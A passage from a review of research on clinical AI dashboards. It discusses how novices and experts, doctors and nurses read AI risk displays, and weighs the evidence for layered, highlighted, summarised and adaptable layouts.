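| Numeracy and graph reading | Mostly the same | Percentages, axes and intervals take some people longer |
| Setting | A clinic may lack a test that the model uses | Unfamiliar units need converting, and an emergency leaves less time to read |

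Developers can easily overlook differences between clinical settings because they usually work in only one. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, asked people with health care backgrounds to use a model of heart disease built on records from Cleveland. One participant, who worked in Estonian primary care, pointed out that family doctors there do not have one of the model's inputs, the number of major heart vessels visible on an X-ray examination with dye. The screen also gave cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre, whereas Estonian doctors use millimoles per litre, so a reading of 240 would be about 6.2 in their units. Even experienced doctors would need to convert the figure unless the software let them choose the units.

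### Guidance that helps novices and hinders experts

The best-known theoretical argument for separate designs comes from research on teaching. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps novices stops helping, or even does harm, as learners gain knowledge. *Rethinking pre-training* explains the effect through redundancy. Novices need detailed instructions to build a mental model of the subject. Experts already have one, so reading the instructions and matching them to what they know uses working memory without teaching them anything. In one experiment cited in *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education*, novices learned more from animations with explanatory text, while experts did better without the text.

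A chart might show a dialysis patient's predicted risk of dying within a year rising from 8% to 22% over six visits, with a second line showing albumin falling from 38 to 31 grams per litre. It might also include a note that albumin is now below the usual range, that this can reflect inflammation or poor nutrition, and that the doctor should consider looking for infection.

Without the note, a medical student sees two lines moving in opposite directions and has to remember or look up the normal range for albumin, work out whether a fall of 7 matters, and think of possible causes. The note supplies all three, so the student can concentrate on whether they fit this patient.

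A nephrologist recognises the falling albumin at a glance and has probably thought of infection before reaching the note. Reading the note takes a few seconds and adds nothing. If the patient is already on antibiotics for an infection, the nephrologist also has to work out whether the note refers to that infection or a new one. The nephrologist may instead want the date of the last albumin test, or confirmation that the model took the infection into account. The student might not think to ask for either.

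If the note is merely useless to the nephrologist, it takes up some space and a few seconds, and a hospital might accept that to help its students. There is a true reversal, and a strong reason for the designer to remove the note from experts' screens, only if the note makes their decisions worse.

Research on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices stops helping or even hinders more experienced people, mostly measured learning, whereas a dashboard has to support immediate decisions about patients. The effect may also be weaker in medicine. In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, students chose electrical currents to treat patients with movement problems. Advanced students benefited from studying a completed concept map, a diagram of how the relevant ideas connect, although the theory predicts that they would not need it. According to the paper, reversals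 found in highly structured tasks may not occur in loosely structured ones, such as legal or medical cases. Judging a dialysis patient's risk is closer to a loosely structured task.

By contrast, one study of medical AI found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) include it in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Perhaps only the experts knew enough to judge whether the explanation made sense. Unlike a teaching note, then, an explanation of a prediction may require expertise to use.

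### Skill with numbers and graphs

Numeracy is ease with probabilities, proportions and percentages, while graph literacy is the ability to read charts. A nurse may understand that a 15% risk means 15 in 100 similar patients but still overlook that a chart's axis starts at 10%. *Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption* (2023) reports only a weak correlation (0.26) between the two skills among the 203 American nurses tested.

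In an earlier online experiment, researchers showed 195 home care nurses from two American agencies quality-of-care data as a bar graph, a line graph, a table or a spider graph, which plots each measure along its own spoke. *Optimising data visualisation formats for reporting medication-related care quality indicators* (Meulenbroeks, Urwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar survey of 42 Australian aged care staff, including care workers, nurses and pharmacists.

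| Format | Home care nurses, correct | Aged care staff, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 88% | 79% |
| Table | 81% | 81% |
| Line graph | 77% | 71% |
| Star rating | – | 67% |
| Box plot | – | 53% |
| Spider graph | 41% | – |
| Funnel plot | – | 40% |
| Caterpillar plot | – | 38% |

A funnel plot shows each care home's rate against its size, and a caterpillar plot ranks the homes with an error bar for each. The scoring partly explains the low figures for these two formats. The Australian staff apparently had to answer every question about a format correctly, and the funnel plot had three questions while the table had only one. Someone with an 81% chance of getting each question right would get all three right only 53% of the time, though 40% is still well below that.

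The staff did not seem to notice how much harder some formats were to read. Their median rating for ease of interpretation was "neutral" for both funnel plots and tables, although half as many people read the funnel plots correctly. Asking a group which charts it finds easy is therefore an unreliable way to choose that group's design.

Home care nurses with both low numeracy and low graph literacy understood less in every format, while high graph literacy seemed to help nurses at any level of numeracy. These differences between people are like the first example of students and consultants. Nothing in the published results suggests that any format was best for the weaker readers and worse for the others. Replacing a spider graph with a bar chart would probably help nearly everyone.

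*Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption* reports a direct test of tailoring. Nurses took part from home, using software that gave recommendations as they updated care plans for two fictional palliative care patients over three simulated shifts. One group saw the recommendations as text, another as text with a table, and a third as text with a line graph. In the fourth group, the software gave each nurse the format that was expected to suit their score on a graph literacy test. Nurses in this group who scored up to 10 out of 13 got text, those who scored 11 got the table, and those who scored 12 or 13 got the graph.

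| Group | Nurses | Mean time | Recommendations adopted | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 46 | 21.9 min | 87% | 38.1 |
| Text and graph | 48 | 22.9 min | 88% | 40.4 |
| Text and table | 54 | 20.5 min | 90% | 37.4 |
| Text only | 55 | 17.8 min | 90% | 39.9 |

Tailoring brought no significant benefit in time, adoption or workload. The tailored group was slower than the text-only group, though the difference did not meet the trial's strict threshold for significance (p = 0.04 against a cutoff of 0.016). The graph and table were added to the same text, so nurses who got them had more to read. The recommendations were also simple enough that nearly everyone followed them, so a chart could do little to improve decisions.

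The result most often quoted in favour of tailoring is that nurses with low graph literacy took about 51% longer with the graph than with text alone (95% interval roughly 11% to 106%). Nurses with high graph literacy also seemed to take longer with the graph, by about 20%, but only the low-literacy result was significant. The ratio of graph time to text time was 1.26 times as large for low scorers as for high scorers, with an interval from about 0.85 to 1.86, so the trial does not establish that the groups reacted differently. There was also no sign that good graph readers were quicker with graphs, which was the assumption behind giving graphs to them.

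A nurse could get 10 of the 13 questions right and still be in the "low" group, so the trial might have found more in people who struggle with charts. The researchers wrote to 38,700 nurses to get their sample, and those who volunteered for a study on their own computers were probably more comfortable with screens than most.

### Doctors, nurses and the people who build the software

Clinicians and developers seem to want different information about a model. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes interviews in the Netherlands with eight hospital clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians wanted to know whose data the model had been trained on, to judge whether it applied to their patient. One gave the example of a model that did not cover pregnant women or people with a body mass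 index over 30.

They also found the usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), hard to act on. It measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know how many patients the model would miss or wrongly flag at a particular threshold. Some of the AI experts agreed that developers prioritize a high AUC over usefulness.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed the interviews and concluded that information needs depend on a person's role and clinical context. Clinicians cared most about how to use and act on the output, while AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The two papers use the same 16 interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

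The interviews provide little evidence about differences between types of clinician, since no specialty had more than two representatives and no nurses took part. But clinicians did disagree in ways that their job titles would not predict. Some AI experts suggested that the software should refuse to make predictions for patients outside its intended range. One clinician objected that a person of 72 may be fitter than their age suggests, so the doctor should decide. Another clinician preferred a long academic checklist for learning about a model and a one-page summary for using it in the clinic, so a single "doctor's version" would not meet both needs.

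*A Real-Time Autonomous Dashboard for the Emergency Department* (Yoo, Jung and colleagues, 2018) compares doctors' and nurses' ratings of a wall-mounted screen in a Seoul emergency department. The screen shows the department's floor plan, with a symbol for each patient and colours for delays, but gives no AI advice. After five years of use and several revisions, 25 physicians gave it an average SUS score of 67.50 and 27 nurses gave it an average of 67.69.

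The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 6 points either way for the difference between physicians' and nurses' SUS scores, so a moderate gap is still possible. But the two groups' ratings were also close on individual items. The largest difference was in wanting to use the dashboard frequently, where physicians averaged 4.52 out of 5 and nurses 4.15. That difference alone would put physicians about 0.9 SUS points ahead, but small differences on the other items offset it.

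Physicians and nurses used the screen for different purposes. According to Yoo and colleagues, the summary of tests in progress helps a physician plan the diagnosis and a nurse decide which test a patient should have first. If the queue for a CT scan is long, the nurse can send the patient for an X-ray in the meantime. One display can serve both roles when they need the same facts. The result may not carry over to a dashboard with risk scores and explanations, where one group may need items that the other would have to search past. It may also depend on who took part, since the nurses were triage or charge nurses, who coordinate the department much as senior physicians do, and everyone had had time to get used to the screen.

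### A chat assistant and a dashboard

Barbu and colleagues compared a dashboard with tabs and charts to an assistant that answered typed questions. Both gave the same explanations of the heart disease model. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other misconduct. Three of the remaining five gave interviews. The sample is too small to show how common any preference is, but the results can suggest ideas for a larger study.

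When the researchers asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five participants answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that contributed most to predictions across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings in neighbouring panels, and two participants wrote that they could not tell which one applied. The assistant also confused one participant, who thought the language model behind the chat predicted heart disease, though a separate program made the predictions.

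Most participants found the assistant easier to use than the dashboard, with a median advantage of two points on a five-point scale. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two the same. That would fit the idea that novices gain more from guidance, but one person's ratings are not enough to support it. In the interviews, a physiotherapy graduate struggled with the statistical terms, a public health student with a confusing menu and the lack of a conversation history, and a radiotherapy student with making graphs. Despite their different backgrounds and difficulties, all three wanted a tool that combined the chat and the dashboard.

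### Whether experience predicts who gains from AI

Several reviews have examined whether AI advice helps novices more than experts. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports that trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally gained the most, while experienced radiologists had less to gain. Jackson and colleagues found more mixed results across medicine. Of 17 studies that compared the improvement, nine found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. This count is not conclusive, because some of the nine studies may have been too small to detect a difference.

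Experts also tended to be more sceptical of the AI. They trusted it less or found it less helpful in four of five studies. They followed its advice less often in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear relationship between expertise and following advice.

The most detailed evidence against using experience as a guide comes from a 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists. They read chest X-rays with and without an AI that gave probabilities for 15 findings. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's probabilities were from the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much the AI changed that error. The effect on individual radiologists ranged from reducing their error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Their average errors without AI ranged from 6 to 14 points, so these changes were large enough to matter for some of them.

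The researchers used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would gain more from AI assistance. Together, these factors did not identify them. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, while those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. The AI's accuracy on a case was a much better predictor. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, radiologists improved by 0.7 points, but when it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 17.

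This contradicts the fracture review less directly than it may seem, because all 140 participants were radiologists and their experience differed less than a specialist's does from an emergency physician's. A hospital might reasonably expect trainees to gain more from AI than consultants and still be unable to predict which consultants will gain.

The radiologists' unaided accuracy did not reliably predict how much they gained from AI either. A radiologist who misjudges several unaided cases through bad luck will probably do better on the next ones, with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to label that radiologist as weak and to measure improvement, they will credit the AI with the return to normal. When the study's researchers deliberately analyzed their data this way, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about a third of a point of improvement (p < 0.001). When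 they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer significant. Researchers can avoid this error by grouping clinicians by years of experience instead of by their scores in the same test.

### Individuals and groups

On some measures, individuals differ more than groups do. In the Seoul survey, the average physician and the average nurse differed by 0.2 SUS points, while two physicians picked at random would typically differ by about 13. The average scores of the junior and senior clinicians who tested AICare differed by 7.6 points, also less than the spread among individuals.

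The pattern is different for unaided performance. *Bridging the experience gap* compared senior anaesthesiologists with juniors working alone and juniors using a language model. Seniors scored 91.7 for accuracy, juniors alone 61.7 and juniors with AI 86.0. Individual scores still varied after allowing for these group averages, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, but the 30-point gap between seniors and unaided juniors is much larger. Job title is therefore a useful guide to how well a clinician will do without help. The experiment had no group of seniors with AI, so it cannot show whether they would have gained less than the juniors did.

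*Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* recommends that teachers assess a learner's stage of development rather than rely on year of training alone. The same caution applies to a dashboard that assigns layouts by job title, because a senior doctor who has just moved to a new specialty may need the notes written for students.

### How to test for a group difference

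To find out whether groups need different designs, researchers should have members of each group use both designs and then estimate the interaction:

interaction = (B − A in group 1) − (B − A in group 2)

If students gain 12 points from design B and consultants gain 2, the interaction is 10 points. Its uncertainty combines the uncertainty of both gains:

standard error of the interaction = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

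If each gain had a standard error of 4 points, the students' 12-point gain would be statistically significant and the consultants' 2-point gain would not. But the interaction, which is the 10-point difference between those gains, would have a standard error of about 5.7 and a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 21. Two separate tests would therefore suggest that only students benefit, even though the data are also compatible with equal benefits.

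A non-significant interaction does not prove that groups benefit equally. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated their assessments of patients more highly when they had a report from an AI tool. The estimated interaction between having the report and length of employment was −0.23 (95% interval −0.46 to 0.01, p = 0.063). The paper interprets this as suggesting similar benefits for everyone, but nearly all of the interval is below zero, so longer-serving clinicians may well have benefited less.

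Detecting a difference in gain between user groups, known as an interaction, takes a large sample. If researchers divide their participants into two equal groups, they estimate each group's gain from half as many people, which doubles the variance of the estimate. Subtracting one gain from the other doubles the variance again, so they would need four times as many participants to estimate the interaction as precisely as the overall gain. Many studies of medical AI are far too small for this. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies with a median of 5.5 readers. One study had only one junior and one senior radiologist, so any difference between them could just as easily come from the individuals as from their seniority.

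Fewer people are enough if the aim is only to discover what goes wrong. If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that it occurs at least once among n of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A usability test with 15 users has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of users. The chance falls to 41% with five users and 27% with three, the number of obstetric clinicians who tested AICare. These figures assume that the users are a random sample, that they all do the task in which the problem occurs, and that someone notices the problem when it occurs.

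These numbers apply to each group separately. Suppose 30% of nurses misread a certain chart and no doctors do. A test with 15 participants has a 66% chance of including a nurse who misreads the chart if 12 are doctors and three are nurses, and a more than 99% chance if all 15 are nurses.

Fifteen people per group are still too few to compare average ratings. If SUS scores in each group have a standard deviation of 12, as the physicians' scores did in Seoul, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 15 is about 9 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 45 people in each group.

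## Layered, summarised and adaptable displays

Few hospitals could recruit enough staff to test a separate dashboard for every user group, but they can change how a single dashboard presents a large record. The table compares four common ways of doing this. Researchers have tested how written summaries affect clinical judgements and completed work. The evidence for the other three methods is mostly clinicians' opinions.

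| Response | Shown first | Held back | Who or what decides | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive disclosure | A short overview | The detail, until someone asks for it | The designer, then the user | Ratings and interviews |
| Selective highlighting | The items a doctor is likely to want | Nothing, but other items stand out less | A model trained on doctors' past behaviour | Predictions of what doctors look for, and opinions |
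| Written summary | A few sentences or a page | Most of the record | A language model | Risk estimates, finished work and ratings |
| Adjustable layout | Whatever has the best place on the screen | Items in worse places or on other pages | The user, a job title or an algorithm | Opinions |

### Progressive disclosure

After testing AICare, Zhu and colleagues proposed a layered version to address the clutter several clinicians had complained about. The first layer would show only the overall risk trend and the three features that contributed most to the prediction. The full feature list and the comparison with other patients would appear when the clinician asked for them or when the software detected an anomaly.

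A doctor in Xuzhou might then see a dialysis patient's risk rising over six visits, with albumin, age and haemoglobin listed as the main drivers. One click would show the other 37 features, or the other 86 in the Beijing kidney department.

The display first shows the three features that the model ranks as most important to its prediction, which are not necessarily the most important to the doctor. A potassium level that needs treatment today may contribute little to an estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year, so it could be in the hidden layer. An automatic trigger would prevent this only if it worked independently of the ranking, for example by displaying any potassium value beyond a fixed danger limit.

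Zhu and colleagues expect experts to open the second layer only when the first contradicts their intuition. This saves time when the first layer and the doctor are both right, but the doctor has no reason to look further when both are wrong in the same way.

A layered display depends on clinicians opening the second layer for the patients who need it. Suppose that layer holds a decisive fact for 50 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians open it for 400. They will find about 20 of the 50 facts if they choose the 400 at random, but 45 if the 400 include nine in ten of the patients who need it. The usage log would show a 40% opening rate either way, so a hospital would have to test the layout with cases in which it had placed an important fact in the second layer.

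Nobody has yet tested the layered version of AICare in this way. The existing screen recordings cannot replace such a test because clinicians always had access to the full list. The researchers also counted how often clinicians paged through it, whether or not the lower-ranked features mattered for that patient.

### Selective highlighting

The learning electronic medical record, a University of Pittsburgh project, leaves all the data in place and highlights the items a physician is predicted to want. Its developers record which data intensive care physicians seek when they review patients, then train statistical models to predict, from a new patient's condition, which items a physician would want to see. In early tests the best models reached an area under the curve of 0.92, which means they would rank a sought item above an unsought one 92% of the time.

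Training requires many labelled examples, and physicians have little time to mark every relevant item by hand. The Pittsburgh researchers therefore tested whether a cheap eye tracker could produce the labels automatically, by treating the items a physician looked at as relevant. These labels matched the physicians' own markings for 69% of all items (accuracy). Of the items labelled relevant, the physicians had also marked 53% (precision).

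The accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If both figures come from the same pool of items, physicians had marked between 31% and 35% of the items as relevant, so labelling every item irrelevant would have been right 65% to 69% of the time. The precision is more encouraging, since only about a third of items picked at random would have been relevant, but nearly half of the "relevant" labels were still wrong. A physician may look at an item because it is confusing, next to something important or at the top of the page.

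Even with perfect labels, the models would learn what physicians looked at, not what they should have looked at. If physicians on a unit rarely check when a bleeding patient last started a new drug, the model will give the drug list a low priority. The highlights will then direct attention elsewhere, and physicians will probably open the list even less often. If the developers retrain the model on that behaviour, the habit will look more justified. A high area under the curve cannot reveal the error, because the model is predicting the habit accurately.

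The developers could weaken this loop by switching off the highlights for a random share of patients and training the model only on those patients. They could also train it on cases in which reviewers already know which facts mattered.

The Pittsburgh team observed and interviewed five intensive care fellows, then held a focus group of five, two of whom had also been interviewed. The physicians liked the idea of highlighting but foresaw part of the danger, worrying that people who relied on the highlights would miss something important. They wanted the remaining data to stay within easy reach and a way to tell the system when a highlight was inappropriate. They were judging paper prototypes, so their approval is evidence that they liked highlighting, but it does not show whether highlighting changes what physicians notice or decide.

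### A narrative dashboard for mental health

A written summary goes further than highlighting because it replaces most of the data with sentences. Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, describe a dashboard for psychiatrists, psychologists and counsellors that combines clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaire scores and data from phones and wearables, such as step counts and sleep.

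Five mental health experts helped design the software over two months. The first prototypes consisted mainly of charts, which the experts found overwhelming and hard to interpret. They preferred plain text, with charts available on demand. One said that clinicians often have only about five minutes to review a patient before a session. The experts also wanted the software to avoid diagnostic language and link every statement to its source.

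The final version opens with a recap of the last session. Below the recap, statements of under 15 words describe what has changed since then and are sorted into biological, psychological and social findings. A button on each statement opens a second layer with the charts and passages it is based on.

Software selects and ranks findings before the clinician sees them. Statistical rules detect trends and unusual values, while a language model selects questions to investigate and writes the statements. In one step, the model generates at least 15 findings, and the system keeps four to six. The dashboard then places findings that draw on several sources above those from a single source, so a worrying answer on one questionnaire could appear below a minor change found in both sleep data and notes.

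Sixteen licensed clinicians compared MIND with a conventional dashboard that had the same data under four tabs. With each dashboard, they reviewed a different simulated patient for six minutes and then summarised that patient's condition aloud. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality rated | MIND | Tabbed dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden findings | 5.75 | 3.93 |
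| Supports decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 |
| Could save time | 6.25 | 4.69 |
| Easy to interpret | 5.63 | 5.13 |
| Clinically relevant | 6.13 | 6.13 |
| Trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and all 16 clinicians preferred MIND. However, workload, measured with the NASA-TLX, did not differ significantly, and overall SUS scores were similar. MIND scored higher on whether clinicians would want to use the system frequently (3.94 against 2.94 out of 5), while the tabbed version scored slightly, but not significantly, better on simplicity. One participant called MIND "busy and crowded", and another thought it had too much text.

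Zou and colleagues take the unchanged workload as a sign that clinicians kept control of their own decisions. It could equally mean that the narrative did not make the task easier, or that 16 people were too few to detect a modest benefit.

This study tested preferences. The researchers told participants that nobody would grade their reviews, so the decision-support ratings show how helpful MIND felt. The time-saving rating is also an impression, since everyone had the same six minutes. The participants were unusually favourable to AI, with an average attitude score of 8.06 out of 10.

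Several clinicians said in the interviews that they trusted the first layer because they could open the second. One would generally trust the AI "as long as I can check the raw data myself", while another trusted it "fully". Layered displays call for caution because a link to the second layer can reassure clinicians even if they never click on it.

### Cerebra and dementia risk

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a summarising dashboard on clinical judgements in *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (2026). Their system, Cerebra, analyses a patient's coded records, notes and scans separately and then combines the results. The dashboard shows the predicted risk of a dementia diagnosis within three years, the main risk factors, the evidence for them and suggested next steps. Clinicians can type questions to get more detail.

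Three neurologists and three primary care physicians each assessed 40 patients, 20 with the dashboard and 20 without it. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of two reading sequences. Half of the patients were at high risk.

| | Without Cerebra | With Cerebra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.8% | 83.3% |
| Sensitivity (high-risk patients identified) | 58.0% | 87.8% |
| Specificity (low-risk patients identified) | 73.5% | 78.7% |

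The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 29 points for the gain in accuracy. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 240 assessments came from only six people and 40 patients. The interval for the change in specificity is about −12 to 23 points, so the dashboard may have increased or reduced false alarms.

This is better evidence than a preference rating, but it does not establish that the layout or the summary helped. The comparison material already included summarised findings. Cerebra added a risk estimate, and clinicians could have become more accurate just by copying it. Liu and colleagues did not report separately how often clinicians followed the estimate when it was wrong, so considerable overreliance is possible despite the gain in accuracy.

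The experiment's mix of patients also makes the result look better than it is. In the hospital data used to develop Cerebra, only about 5% of cases were positive. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same for 1,000 such patients, clinicians with the dashboard would identify 44 of the 50 who went on to develop dementia, compared with 29 without it. They would also flag about 200 who did not, so roughly four in five flags would be false alarms, compared with about one in five in the experiment.

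### Errors and omissions in AI-written summaries

A summary can contain false statements or omit important true ones, and the false statements are much easier to count. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) measured false statements in summaries from ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians type questions about a patient's record. Summaries were the most common request. Software broke each summary into separate claims and checked them against the record.

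The summaries contained an estimated average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. A hallucination was a claim with no support in the record, such as an undocumented procedure. An inaccuracy was a claim that contradicted the record, such as a laboratory value given as 5.0 when it was 3.5.

These estimates may be too high. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, used a similar automatic check on a record-searching tool at Duke University. They reviewed some of the outputs by hand and found that the patient's chart supported most of the claims the check had flagged as errors.

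The method also fails to detect omissions, because it checks only the claims that are in the summary. A summary that leaves out a severe drug allergy gets no penalty. Shorter summaries will tend to score better, since they contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

Measuring omissions in a summary requires knowing what it should have included. At NYU Langone Health in New York, physicians compared AI-written and physician-written summaries of patients' hospital stays. They rated the AI drafts higher on completeness and about the same on conciseness and cohesion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. But *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* reports that the raters had only ten minutes with each patient's record. The stays had lasted four to eight days, and an omitted fact that took more than ten minutes to find would probably not have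 lowered the rating.

The Duke trial had a stronger check because senior physicians wrote realistic tasks for patients whose charts they already knew, and later scored the results without knowing whether Scout had been used. Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record. Scout links every claim to its source, and participants had to verify their work.

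Scout cut the average time per case from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, a 37.6% reduction (95% interval 31% to 44%), and lowered perceived workload. Accuracy, completeness and relevance all stayed within the limit Gao and colleagues had set in advance, which was an average loss of less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

This is good evidence that people who check the AI's work can save time without producing noticeably worse work on average, but it is weaker evidence about rare but serious failures. If Scout had lowered the completeness score by 8 points in two of every 100 cases, the average would have fallen by only 0.16. The trial scored the work after people had checked it, so clinicians who skip the checking might do worse.

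### How a short summary can feel easier and hide a decisive fact

Suppose a patient's record contains 12,000 words of notes, which would take 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A 120-word AI summary takes half a minute. The summary correctly describes the patient's kidney disease, recent infection and current drugs, but omits a two-year-old note about a severe reaction to the dye used in some scans. A doctor reads the summary and orders a scan with that dye.

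Every claim in the summary is true, so an automatic check would find no errors. The doctor would report little mental demand or effort on the NASA-TLX, and would probably rate their performance highly because they don't know about the missing note. The omission also reduces the workload, since a doctor who had seen the note would have had to weigh the risk and perhaps choose another scan.

Links to the sources can help a doctor check a statement that seems false, but they do not show which facts the summary leaves out. The reduced intensive care screen also left out information, but its designers had chosen the contents in advance. A language model may select different facts for each patient, so clinicians cannot learn what it usually omits. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping a few items, such as allergies and blood thinners, in a fixed list that the model cannot shorten.

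Trials in clinics suggest that summaries can reduce workload without saving much time. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day trial in which researchers randomly assigned 284 outpatient physicians to have AI chart summaries or continue as usual. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that workload was 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale (about 7 points out of 100) for physicians with the summaries. The summaries saved 1.2 seconds per encounter.

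The physicians interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries overall, and the monthly share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. More than half (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limits. The fall in workload is surprising given such low use. Physicians may have used the summaries for the patients with the longest records, where help matters most, or read them without clicking. Knowing that they had the new tool could also have affected their questionnaire answers.

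A Stanford pilot of AI-written discharge summaries had similar results. Stanford (2026) reports rare errors, less burnout and a modest saving of time. TechTarget reports that physicians in what appears to be the same pilot saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, but nearly a third of them thought they had saved more than 15. Clinicians' estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much time a summary saves. Cognitive load increased for three of the ten physicians.

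### Layouts set by the user, the role or an algorithm

The Pittsburgh interviews also showed why clinicians want to arrange their own screens. Each physician opened a small part of the record in their own order, and they were concerned that they could not tailor the system to their needs. Some also used index cards and other paper notes to mark items that needed discussion or attention. In another set of interviews, about a display of early warning scores, clinicians wanted different time spans, such as three days of trends in intensive care and a shorter period in the emergency department. Neither set of interviews tested whether clinicians make better decisions with screens they have arranged themselves.

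A layout that a doctor customises reflects that doctor's habits, including bad ones. A doctor who never thinks about drug interactions is unlikely to give the drug list a prominent place. Building the layout also takes time, and a doctor on a short rotation may not use it long enough to save that time.

Layouts that differ between users can also cause problems for colleagues. A nurse who phones a doctor about "the red value at the top right" needs the doctor's screen to show the same value there. A trainer cannot show 30 new staff where to find the potassium result if it is in a different place on each person's screen, and a doctor who borrows a colleague's computer may overlook a result that is missing from that colleague's layout.

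Role-based layouts avoid some of this, because all the nurses on a ward can learn the same screen. The hospital can also check each version before anyone uses it. But nurses and doctors would still see different screens during the same emergency, and a job title is only a rough guide to what a person needs. Zhu and colleagues plan a version of AICare that adapts to expertise, with more guidance for novices and faster checking for experts. The expertise reversal effect gives some theoretical support for this plan, but they have not yet built or tested the adaptive version.

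An algorithm can adjust the layout for each patient without any work by the user, but the user can then no longer rely on remembering where things are. Suppose the algorithm moves the item it predicts a doctor will want to the top of the screen. If a correct prediction saves 2 seconds and a wrong one adds 3, because the doctor has to search for an item that has moved, more than 60% of the predictions must be correct to save time overall. That calculation leaves out the more serious possibility that the doctor doesn't find the item and assumes there is no result.

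Highlighting an item in place avoids the disruption of moving it. The Pittsburgh focus group suggested another compromise, in which fixed boxes hold the data that matter for every patient and a separate area changes with the diagnosis. Colleagues could then refer to the fixed boxes over the phone, and trainers could teach their positions once. Colours need the same consistency. One clinician in the early warning interviews cautioned that staff already rely on the colours and bold type in their record to direct their attention, so a new display that gave red a different meaning would cause problems even if its layout never changed.
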